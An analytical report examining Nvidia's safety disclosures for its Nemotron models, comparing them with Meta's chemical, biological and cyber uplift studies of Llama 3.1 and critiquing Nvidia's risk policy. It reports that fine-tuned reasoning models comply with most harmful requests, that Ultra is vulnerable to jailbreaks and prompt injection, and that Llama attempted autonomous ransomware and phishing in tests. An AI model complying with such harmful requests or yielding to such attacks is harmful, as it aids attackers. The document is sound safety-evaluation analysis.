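| Instruct model card | AEGIS, garak, human red teaming | None |
| Instruct safety subcard | None | None |
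| Base model card and safety subcard | None | None |

Nvidia advises readers to consult the model card, *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct*, but the card has only one line on each of the three methods and no scores. Its "Safety & Security" subcard covers only uses, licences and access, as do the safety subcards of Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Nvidia's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base*. Nvidia warns in the base version's main card that the model may produce toxic or inaccurate text, but reports no safety evaluation there.

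The AEGIS results cannot substitute for dangerous-capability tests, because they describe the fine-tuned instruct version. Anyone can also download the base version, which Nvidia encourages users to customise.

The announcement is accurate about adversarial tests, since garak and red teaming are both adversarial. "Performed well" is a fair summary of the AEGIS result but not of the jailbreak result. Customers who read only the announcement and the model card would not learn that the model was easy to jailbreak or that it sometimes agreed to write malware. They might also take "extensive safety evaluation" to cover weapons and cyberattacks, but nothing in the more detailed documents supports that.

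A summary on Nvidia's developer site, labeled as AI-generated, describes human red teaming as a critical part of the company's release decisions and says the findings feed into its model cards. The card for Nemotron-4 340B mentions human red teaming but includes no findings from it. Nvidia also calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" in the cards, and asks developers to make sure the model suits their industry and to address unforeseen misuse. A hospital or bank can do that for its own application, but it has no influence over how others who download the model use it.

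### What Nvidia did not report

The technical report, its eight appendices, and the cards and subcards in the table contain no tests of CBRN capability, cyberattack skill, or autonomy. One appendix lists "incapable tasks", such as reading a web page or ordering a pizza, but these are examples of requests the model cannot carry out by itself, which Nvidia used to train it to decline them. They do not measure how far it could get with suitable tools. The report also gives the reward version a safety score of 91.5 on the RewardBench benchmark, but this measures how well it picks the better of two answers.

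For Nemotron-4 340B, dangerous-capability testing is therefore "not reported", which leaves open whether Nvidia did any.

Ordinary benchmarks suggest that Nemotron-4 340B added little danger in 2024. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, the instruct version solved 73.2%, while Llama-3-70B solved 81.7% and Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B solved 86.0%. Both competitors had open weights, so someone who wanted help with malicious code probably already had better options. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Nemotron scored 78.7%, slightly ahead of Llama-3-70B at 77.2%. It could also handle only 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, which would have made long unsupervised tasks difficult.

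These scores are indirect evidence, weakest for biology, where a general exam can miss specialised laboratory knowledge. Still, they would have supported a short argument that the model offered little uplift over what people could already download. Nvidia published the scores and its safety tests in the same report but did not make that argument there.

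## Llama-Nemotron Ultra: a model built on Meta's Llama

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and released it in April 2025, less than nine months after Meta published the original. Meta had tested whether Llama could help people plan chemical or biological attacks or break into computers, and published the results. Nvidia then made the model smaller and much better at reasoning. Ultra's technical report and model card contain no dangerous-capability tests of the new version, so a reader who wants to judge its risks has to start from Meta's results and work out how far they still apply.

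### How Nvidia made Ultra

Nvidia wanted a version of Llama 3.1 405B that would run quickly on one server with eight of its H100 chips. Meta's model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which relates a word to the words before it, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word separately. *Llama-Nemotron* describes how Nvidia built a library of substitute blocks that needed less computation. Some had no attention layer, and others had a feed-forward layer as small as a tenth of the original. Nvidia trained each substitute to copy the behaviour of the block it might replace, then used an optimisation program to choose one version of each block within set limits on speed and memory.

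Removing some attention layers left several feed-forward layers next to each other, and Nvidia merged these into fewer, wider layers that could run at the same time. The resulting model has 253 billion parameters instead of 405 billion and responds about 1.7 times as fast.

Nvidia had trained the substitutes separately, so they did not work together perfectly at first. Nvidia repaired the model with 65 billion tokens of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, and 88 billion tokens of further pretraining. The model then scored 88.1% on MMLU, the broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. It was already better at mathematics, scoring 80.4% on a set of 500 problems compared with Llama's 69.6%.

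Nvidia then fine-tuned the model on about 33 million examples, of which 67% were mathematics, 31% code and 2% science. Most of the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Nvidia generated some of the science questions with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using Nemotron-4 340B to define topics in subjects such as physics, biology and chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each question several times. Where nobody had supplied a correct answer, Nvidia used the one that DeepSeek-R1 gave most often. Ultra learned to write out its reasoning in the same way, and users can switch this mode on or off.

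Training by imitation brought Ultra close to DeepSeek-R1's performance but not past it, so Nvidia turned to reinforcement learning on scientific reasoning. Ultra answered each question sixteen times, another Llama model checked its answers against the correct one, and the training made responses that reached the correct answer more likely. Nvidia discarded questions that a smaller Llama-Nemotron model got right at least three-quarters of the time, and arranged the rest roughly from easy to hard. This stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly ten days on Nvidia's 576 chips. Nvidia then ran two short rounds of training, one on following instructions and one on general helpfulness.

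Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to the model card reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*. Nvidia's reinforcement learning therefore added less than 0.5% to that total, but it raised the test scores by a much larger percentage.

### How the scores changed

The table gives scores in percent from *Llama-Nemotron*. Ultra's are with the reasoning mode on.

| Benchmark | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | Ultra after fine-tuning | Ultra as released |
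|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 43.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics problems | 66.2 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| BFCL V2 Live | Calling software tools | 58.7 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |

GPQA-Diamond offers four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. On the crude assumption that each model could answer some questions and picked at random on the rest, Llama could answer about 25% of them and Ultra about 68%. Some of the improvement remains with reasoning mode off, when Ultra scores 56.6%.

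These comparisons are approximate. Nvidia gives Llama two different scores on MATH500 in the same report, 69.6% and 66.2%. Meta reported 50.7% for Llama on GPQA, without specifying whether it used the Diamond questions. If that is the fairer baseline, Ultra gained 25 points rather than 33. Nvidia also tracked GPQA-Diamond scores throughout reinforcement learning and chose which version of the model to keep based on its results on some of the reasoning benchmarks, which may have raised the final score slightly. However, it removed training questions that closely resembled those in the benchmark. None of this could account for a gain of 25 points or more.

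The gain shows that Ultra is much better than Llama at hard technical problems with a definite answer. That ability would help someone trying to make a weapon work out why a procedure failed. But Nvidia does not break the score down by subject, so physics could account for much of the improvement. An attack also requires the ability to obtain restricted materials, work in a laboratory and avoid attention, which multiple-choice questions do not test.

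DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were already public, scored 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, 4.5 points below Ultra. This is a reasonable argument that Ultra's release made little difference, but it assumes that DeepSeek-R1 is harmless or can no longer be withdrawn, and Meta's tests are not evidence for either.

### What Meta tested on Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's controlled trial of chemical and biological uplift. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how they would acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and retrieve passages from hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in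 advance.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded each stage of each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. They used a Delphi process, a structured way to compare and revise their judgements. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed the chemical and biological scenarios, and the 405-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the threat from chemical and biological weapons.

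The trial measured uplift directly and gave the model useful tools. Its main weakness is the reporting. Meta did a preliminary study to work out how many teams it needed, but its account of the trial gives neither that number nor the teams' scores. "No significant uplift" could mean that the two groups did equally badly, or that the Llama teams did somewhat better but the trial was too small to be sure. Meta also doesn't specify in that account whether participants used a version of Llama that refused dangerous requests. If they did, refusals may partly explain the lack of uplift.

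*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 405B helps people carry out cyberattacks. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds in other fields. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge without an AI model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3.1 405B. They could search the internet during both.

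Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with Llama and were about nine minutes faster per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. Everyone also worked without Llama first, so practice may have improved their results with Llama, although some volunteers may have been short of time by then. The study is good evidence against a large benefit for novices but does not rule out a moderate one.

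Meta also tested what Llama could do without a human attacker. In a simulated ransomware attack, the model wrote and ran its own commands against a Windows machine with known flaws. Meta reports 23 runs with the 405-billion-parameter model and 20 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Both models were good at finding open ports and network services. They sometimes identified the flaws, but every attempt to exploit them failed.

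The other results were mixed. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, by more than 20% at exploiting flaws in very small programs. In simulated phishing conversations, human graders rated Llama's persuasiveness at 2.62 out of 5 on average, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Meta used a version of Llama without the usual safety training for the phishing test.

Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) summarised these results as showing no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B in cyberattacks or in chemical and biological weapons. The model card lists three critical risk areas: CBRN and explosives, child safety, and cyberattacks. For the first, it describes tests related only to chemical and biological weapons. The list omits AI research, self-replication and evading oversight, so the ransomware simulation comes closest to testing autonomy.

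Even with these gaps, Meta reported far more than Nvidia had for Nemotron-4 340B a month earlier. Both companies were publishing large open-weight models, so the divide between open and closed developers does not fully explain the difference in disclosure.

### What Nvidia reported about Ultra's safety

*Llama-Nemotron* contains no safety evaluation results, whether for content safety, safeguards or dangerous capabilities. Its evaluation sections cover reasoning, coding, instruction-following, tool use, conversation and the ability to judge other models' answers. Safety appears in only two places, one of which is the fine-tuning data, which included 31,426 safety examples, about 0.1% of the total.

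Nvidia's list of contributors names fifteen people under "Evaluations and Safety", including Ghosh, who led the work on the AEGIS dataset, and Derczynski and Galinkin, who built the garak scanner. It would be odd for Nvidia to assign these people and run no safety tests, so it probably ran some and left out the results. The list doesn't indicate whether any tests covered dangerous capabilities.

Nvidia's model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, gives scores on six benchmarks of ability and none on safety. In the "Explainability" subcard, Nvidia warns that the model "demonstrates weakness to alignment-breaking attacks" and advises users to add guardrails, which are separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. It adds that instruction training has made Ultra more susceptible to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which could let an attacker run code on the user's systems if the model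 is used in an agent without proper security controls. The bias subcard lists "None" under measures taken against unwanted bias.

The warning about attacks is candid and useful, and it suggests that somebody tried them. But it includes no success rate, no comparison with Llama and no list of the subjects on which the attacks worked. A bank would have to test the model against these attacks itself to know whether its filters were good enough.

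Nvidia is more open than many developers about where its model came from. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They object that developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models shaped their own, so users cannot tell where a model's refusals or other safety behaviour came from. Nvidia's technical report names Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and explains what each was used for. The model card names Llama and Qwen but omits DeepSeek-R1, the source of much of Ultra's reasoning.

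Chae and colleagues also found CBRN-related terms in 256 of the cards, though some of these may be passing mentions rather than test results. Ultra's card does not mention CBRN weapons.

### Whether Meta's results carry over

Nvidia cites Meta's paper as the source of the Llama models, but does not mention the uplift studies or claim in either document that Meta's tests cover Ultra. That claim would still be the natural defence of releasing Ultra without new tests, and it is partly sound.

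Most of Ultra's factual knowledge probably came from Meta's pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia's repair work added only about 1% more tokens, and the MMLU score barely changed. More than 97% of the fine-tuning examples were mathematics and code, which are unlikely sources of new facts about pathogens or nerve agents. Ultra may even have lost some obscure knowledge when Nvidia removed 152 billion parameters, and MMLU would probably not detect the loss. If Llama lacked the knowledge to help Meta's teams, Ultra probably lacks it too.

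But a lack of facts may not have held those teams back. Even the control teams had the internet, and the teams with Llama also had hundreds of papers. With that much information available, a better model would help mainly by choosing between procedures, noticing mistakes and fitting the steps into a plan that works. Those tasks require reasoning, which Nvidia trained Ultra to do.

The same applies to the cyber tests. Llama could find open ports but could not choose and apply a suitable attack. Meta's testers, Wan and colleagues, did not try prompting it to reason step by step, and they warned that others might succeed by fine-tuning the model or building better agent software around it. Nvidia fine-tuned the model, taught it to reason step by step and raised its score for calling software tools from 58.7% to 74.1%. Ultra is therefore close to the kind of model the testers warned about. It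 may still be unable to hack, since skill at competition mathematics may not help much in attacking an unfamiliar network, and Nvidia reports no cyber test that could settle the question.

How much the improvement matters depends on how close Llama already was to being useful. A moderately better model would probably not change Meta's conclusion if both groups in the chemical and biological trial wrote hopeless plans, but it might if the Llama teams were slightly ahead. Meta did not publish the scores that would show which was true. It did publish figures for the hacking study, where novices using Llama were ahead by 22%. A stronger assistant could plausibly turn that into a clear advantage.

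The evidence against carry-over is stronger for refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) describes the loss of safety behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data as a known problem, but one that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of. Reasoning training can have a particularly large effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open-weight reasoning models with the models they were built from. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%, even though they could still classify nearly all of the requests as unsafe when asked.

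The models Yong and Bach tested included a small Nvidia reasoning model but not Ultra, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. They also set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuned models depended on the benchmark and on the system that judged the answers. The exact percentages are therefore an unreliable forecast for Ultra, but a rise from under 5% to at least 60% is too large to dismiss as a measurement artifact.

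Nvidia included safety examples in Ultra's training, which can prevent the problem. In one of the models that Yong and Bach studied, as few as 50 safety examples restored a refusal rate above 95%. Ultra had more than 600 times as many, but they made up only about 0.1% of its training data, compared with roughly 5% for that model. Nvidia describes its safety data in the part of the report about answers written with the reasoning mode off, and does not specify whether Ultra learned to refuse while reasoning. Only a test of Ultra could show whether its refusals are better or worse than Llama's.

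*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of small fine-tuned models, describes reusing such models without repeating the original safety work as a supply-chain risk. The term fits Ultra, because a company that installs it gets weights from Nvidia, most of the knowledge from Meta and much of the reasoning style from DeepSeek. A safety result from any one of them may not apply to the finished model.

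Meta's results are thus fairly good evidence about what Ultra knows, weaker evidence about what it can plan or carry out, and almost no evidence about what it will refuse. Meta did not present them as a guarantee for derived models, and its model card advises developers to do their own safety testing, tailored to their applications, before deploying anything built on Llama. Whether the law requires a company in Nvidia's position to repeat the more serious tests is a separate question.

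Nvidia could easily have repeated some of Meta's tests. Meta published all the automated parts of CyberSecEval 3, including the ransomware simulation and the exploitation challenges, along with Llama's results. Nvidia could have run the same tests on Ultra with its reasoning mode on and reported the difference. A new trial with human teams would have cost far more, but Nvidia could have started by giving both models questions about laboratory troubleshooting, to see whether Ultra's gain on GPQA-Diamond extended to skills that matter for weapons. If it did not, Nvidia would have had a much stronger case for relying on Meta's trial.

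## What Nvidia's risk policy says it will test

Nvidia had a written policy on severe risks before it released Llama-Nemotron Ultra in April 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, was quoting the policy in March. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes how Nvidia scores the risk of an AI product, which hazards it associates with the most capable models and how it tests for them. The current version applies from August 2025, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a newer one. METR's list of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, marks several as updated but not Nvidia's.

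Nvidia promises a wide range of tests in its policy but does not specify any test result that would stop a release. It also discusses weapons and cyberattacks mainly in connection with "frontier" models, a term it defines so narrowly that few models would qualify.

### What Nvidia had already promised

In September 2023 Nvidia announced its support for the Biden administration's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a set of safety commitments. Under them, companies test new models for national security risks, particularly biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. They also publish a report on each significant release. The report should include dangerous-capability evaluations, as far as it is responsible to disclose them.

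These commitments apply to any model more powerful overall than the company's own best. Nemotron-4 340B, released nine months later, was very probably such a model for Nvidia, yet its technical report has no dangerous-capability results. The commitments call for attention to each risk only where it is relevant to the model's capabilities and use, so Nvidia may have decided that a generator of training data did not need such tests, but it did not publish that reasoning.

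Sixteen companies, not including Nvidia, initially signed a second set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British government added more companies on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. Signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by the follow-up summit in Paris, which was due to open three days later.

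The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, is fairly demanding for a voluntary agreement. Signatories promise to assess severe risks before they deploy a frontier model. They also promise to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give examples, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

### The preliminary assessment

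Nvidia's policy has two stages. During the design phase, staff score a product from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria, and the highest score becomes its overall score. The table gives some of the policy's examples.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Interface that only answers requests |
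| 2 | Education, agriculture, financial services | Text generation, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

For example, a chatbot that answers farmers' questions through a website scores 2 for agriculture, 2 for text generation and 1 for autonomy, so its overall score is 2. If Nvidia turned it into an agent that ordered fertiliser without human approval, the autonomy score alone would raise the overall score to 5.

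The score determines who has to approve the product. At 1 or 2, engineers document their evaluation results. At 3, they also document what they did to reduce the risks, and someone reviews this periodically. At 4, the product needs a detailed assessment and approval from a business unit's leader. At 5, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve the assessment.

A frontier model automatically scores 5. For other general-purpose language models, the score depends largely on how the assessor describes them. "Text generation" scores 2, "wide-variety of distinct capabilities" scores 4, and "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5. A model with no intended industry gets the lowest score for use, although a model built for no particular purpose can be used for almost anything. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same model needs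 a detailed assessment.

Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple method has reliability problems but consider it a better guide to risk than training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model). Their view is reasonable, because training compute does not show whether a hospital or a toy shop will use the model. But staff can fill in all three columns from a product description, without running the model, so this stage cannot reveal a dangerous capability that nobody expected.

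Ordinary safeguards do not lower the score, but restricting how the model is used can. Nvidia could lower a score from 5 to 4 by testing the model under well-defined conditions and then using technical controls to prevent its use outside them. This could work for a model on Nvidia's own servers, but not for downloaded weights. Nvidia acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download.

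### The detailed assessment

In the second stage, staff describe the intended use, identify hazards, score them, choose controls and estimate how much risk remains. The score for each hazard is likelihood × severity × observability, which the policy expands as follows:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. The other four factors each score 0.5, 1 or 2, so the lowest possible result is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A higher observability score means the hazard is harder to notice or predict.

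Suppose an assessor compares the hazard that a model helps someone make a biological weapon with the hazard that a chatbot insults its users. The point values below are Nvidia's, but the ratings are illustrative.

| Factor | Help with a biological weapon | Insulting users |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low: 1 | High: 4 |
| Duration | Permanent: 2 | Transient: 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
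| Detectability | Latent: 2 | Easily detected: 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random: 2 | Random: 2 |
| **Risk** | **1 × 3 × 4 = 12** | **4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25** |

The insults score about twice as high as the weapon. If the assessor raised the weapon's frequency from "very low" to "low", the weapon would score 24, still less than the insults. The formula doesn't count the number of people harmed, because severity depends only on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. A hazard with a very low frequency can never score more than 16, even if it could kill millions.

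Nvidia cautions that the exact numbers provide little insight and are mainly useful for comparing risks across models and hazards. Comparison is a sensible use of rough scores, but in this example the comparison is wrong. A formula like this suits frequent, moderate failures, such as a camera misreading road signs, but it needs at least a separate rule for rare catastrophes.

In the policy's example, a model that could spread disinformation has a hazard score of 49, which three controls reduce to 5. No combination of the published values gives 49 (the nearest is 48), though Nvidia labels the example a template and may have meant the numbers as placeholders. The controls are blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can send requests, and adding an invisible watermark to the output. More importantly, people who run their own copy can leave out the first two and probably the third, so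 for an open-weight release the remaining risk could be much closer to 49 than to 5.

The policy doesn't specify how high the remaining risk can be before Nvidia must hold a product back.

### The hazards and the tests

For frontier models, Nvidia lists four hazards:

- **Cyber offence**, such as using AI to find or exploit flaws in computer systems.
- **CBRN risks**, meaning help with developing or using weapons of mass destruction.
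- **Persuasion and manipulation**, including influence operations and disinformation.
- **Discrimination at scale**, such as unlawful bias in automated systems.

Autonomy is missing from the list. It is one of the three criteria in the preliminary assessment, but there it refers to a product's setup, such as whether a human approves its actions, rather than what the model could do by itself. Developers who download a model can connect it to tools and remove the approval step, so the model's capabilities matter more than how Nvidia configured it. The omission also seems inconsistent with the 2023 commitments that Nvidia supported, which cover self-replication.

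Nvidia commits to "comprehensive testing" for systemic risks before public deployment. The wording does not limit this commitment to frontier models, although most of the surrounding discussion is about them. The table separates the methods Nvidia plans to use from those it only describes as available.

| Method | What Nvidia commits to | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | Testing models in extreme but plausible scenarios | Dangerous capabilities |
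| Human red teaming | Using experts to find what benchmarks miss | Safeguards |
| garak | Running it before release as a "highest-priority assessment" | Safeguards |
| WMDP | None; named as an available benchmark | Hazardous knowledge |
| TruthfulQA, FEVER, GLUE | None; named as available | False or misleading content, according to Nvidia |
| BBQ, BOLD | None; named as available | Biased language |
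| MBPP, MoleculeNet, ARC | None; would need adapting | Programming, chemistry, reasoning |

The policy's firmest commitment is to using garak, the scanner that showed Nemotron-4 340B was easy to jailbreak, but garak mostly tests safeguards. The stress tests come closest to dangerous-capability testing, but the policy gives no scenarios, scores or pass marks for them.

Nvidia acknowledges that few public benchmarks target frontier risks. It suggests adapting MBPP, a set of short programming problems, to look for malicious code. MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry data, could show whether a model can generate toxic compounds, and ARC, a set of science questions, could reveal abilities beyond those Nvidia intended. These are reasonable starting points, but the policy does not commit Nvidia to adapting the benchmarks.

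Nvidia's policy also doesn't explain how hard testers should try to draw out a model's full ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and finds that seven state an intention to draw out full ability, but Nvidia's does not. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, mentions fine-tuning a model during testing if its weights will be released. Nvidia has more need of such a rule because it routinely publishes weights.

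According to Simkin and colleagues, Nvidia promises to put all relevant data from the risk evaluation into its model cards. They write that results meant for a card could be calculated with 95–99% statistical confidence, compared with 50% during development. If Nvidia followed this policy and ran a relevant weapons test on a model released after August 2025, the result should be in the card. If it isn't, Nvidia may not have run the test, may not have considered the result relevant or may not have followed its policy.

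### What WMDP can show

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It is the only benchmark the policy names that addresses weapons knowledge without needing changes. Nvidia describes it as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and as a way to check "unlearning" (training a model to lose such knowledge).

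WMDP is most informative when a model does badly. If testers remove a model's refusals and try hard to get correct answers, but it still scores near the 25% expected from guessing, it probably lacks much of the relevant knowledge and would be a poor source of help. A developer could run the test cheaply before every release.

A high WMDP score is harder to interpret, because a multiple-choice test does not measure practical skill or uplift. For an open-weight developer, WMDP works best as a first screen, followed by harder tests for any model that scores high.

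When a model's weights are open, fine-tuning could restore the knowledge that unlearning removed. A developer relying on unlearning should therefore try to reverse it and then run WMDP again.

### Which models count as frontier models

Nvidia defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The definition in the Seoul commitments is very similar, but it covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

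| Source | Models covered |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Stronger than the company's own best model |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | As strong as the most advanced models, or stronger |
| Nvidia's policy, 2025 | Stronger than the most advanced models in existence |

If two companies finished equally capable models a week apart, only the first could count as a frontier model under Nvidia's definition, though both would be equally useful to an attacker. An open-weight model that equalled the best closed one would not count, even if its release gave the public its first access to that level of ability without filters or monitoring. The definition doesn't specify whether a model that is ordinary overall but unusually good at one subject, such as virology, would count. Taken literally, the comparison also includes other companies' unreleased models, which Nvidia has no way to test.

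Nvidia's Seoul pledge still uses the Seoul definition of a frontier model. A Nemotron model that matched the world's best would therefore be covered by the pledge, but it would not be a frontier model under the policy Nvidia wrote to carry out that pledge.

In the same policy, Nvidia states that it is not currently developing frontier models. Under its definition of the term, this was very likely true in August 2025, since it would have been false only if Nvidia had been about to overtake every other developer. But the statement is weak reassurance, because it could be true even if Nvidia was building a model almost as capable as the best, and it does not show whether Nvidia had tested its existing models for dangerous capabilities.

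There is a serious argument for defining frontier models narrowly. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, told a US Senate subcommittee that frontier models are those that "vastly exceed the capabilities of anything we have today". He excluded systems such as ChatGPT and Llama because developers and millions of users had already explored them thoroughly, whereas a much larger model might have new abilities that are hard to detect. On this view, testers should spend their limited time where surprises are most likely. A weaker model adds little danger if an attacker can already get a better one, and requiring every small developer to test for weapons capabilities would be expensive and have almost no benefit.

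This argument is convincing when anybody can download the better model. It would have been a fair defence of Nemotron-4 340B, which had strong open-weight competitors. It is much weaker when the better model is closed, because its developer can block dangerous requests. Millions of ordinary users are also unlikely to discover whether a model helps with weapons, since hardly any of them try to make one. Meta evidently thought this worth testing, as it ran uplift trials on a new version of Llama less than a year after Dally's testimony. SecureBio also found a fault in the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it did not consider a distinct step up from its predecessor.

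A better rule would require Nvidia to compare each new model with the best open-weight models already available, for each hazard. The rule would still exempt many releases from expensive testing, and Nvidia could publish the results of the comparison.

### Thresholds and pausing

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Nvidia's policy is in neither group. METR does count it among the eight with conditions for halting development, but the only evidence it quotes is a sentence that mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Nvidia does not define when a pause would be necessary. It also says that separate risk teams have the authority to intervene in schedules and launches, and that it could withdraw or delete a model as a last resort.

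OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR examined, is more specific than Nvidia's policy. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deployment. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the required standard. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, still makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, used its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to urge OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's own safety advisers and to make its thresholds measurable. Even so, outsiders can compare OpenAI's ratings with a written definition, which they cannot do for Nvidia.

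Vague policies are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so Nvidia could improve its policy considerably by copying its competitors.

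## Nemotron 3: Nano, Super and Ultra

Nvidia released all three Nemotron 3 models after its current risk policy took effect in August 2025, so they are a good test of its promise to include relevant risk-evaluation data in model cards. Ultra matters most because Nvidia describes it as its most capable model yet. Nvidia compares Ultra with other open models on 26 capability benchmarks, but neither the body of its technical report nor its model card gives a score for dangerous capabilities, safeguards or content safety.

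### Nano and Super

Nvidia recommends Nano for narrow jobs inside a larger system of agents, Super for work that involves several agents, and Ultra for the hardest planning, coding and research.

Nvidia trained Super on about 45,000 safety examples. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes them because Nvidia reused them for the larger model. Nvidia collected prompts from various sources and gave each one a response policy, which says how the model should handle that kind of request. Other models then wrote a chain of reasoning about the safety guidelines and a final answer that followed them. This is an improvement on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, for which Nvidia described safety data only with the reasoning mode off.

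For Ultra, Nvidia translated the examples into six more languages. It then translated them back into English and discarded any whose meaning had changed too much, which removed 10–15% in each language. The final set is more than four times the size of Llama-Nemotron Ultra's.

Ultra's report discusses Nano mainly as a source of methods. Nvidia used Nano's recipe for science training data, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, as the starting point for Ultra's recipe. The body of the report does not mention dangerous-capability results for Nano or Super. This is weak evidence about the smaller models, since such results would normally appear in their own technical reports and model cards. If Nvidia had tested Ultra and found little hazardous ability, that result would also have been reassuring about the smaller models.

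### How Nvidia trained Ultra

Nvidia pretrained Ultra in two phases, with 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. Twice during training, the model's errors began to rise. Nvidia traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a time-saving change that stored some numbers too imprecisely. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion, and cut the planned length of the training to avoid it. Nvidia published all this with graphs, including the unexplained failure in its most expensive training run, so it does not seem to withhold awkward results as a general rule.

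After pretraining, Nvidia fine-tuned the model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last main stage was a form of distillation with more than ten specialised teachers. Nvidia developed these from versions of Ultra, training each for one kind of work, such as software engineering, web search or science. Ultra then attempted tasks in every area, and the relevant teacher scored each token it wrote:

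Signal = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(Ultra's probability for the token)

Suppose Ultra wrote a token to which it had given a 20% probability. If the teacher would have given that token 40%, the signal is log 2, or about +0.7, and training makes Ultra more likely to write it in the same position. If the teacher would have given it 10%, the signal is about −0.7, and training makes Ultra less likely to write it. Ultra gets a signal like this for every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might provide only a single signal that a long answer was wrong.

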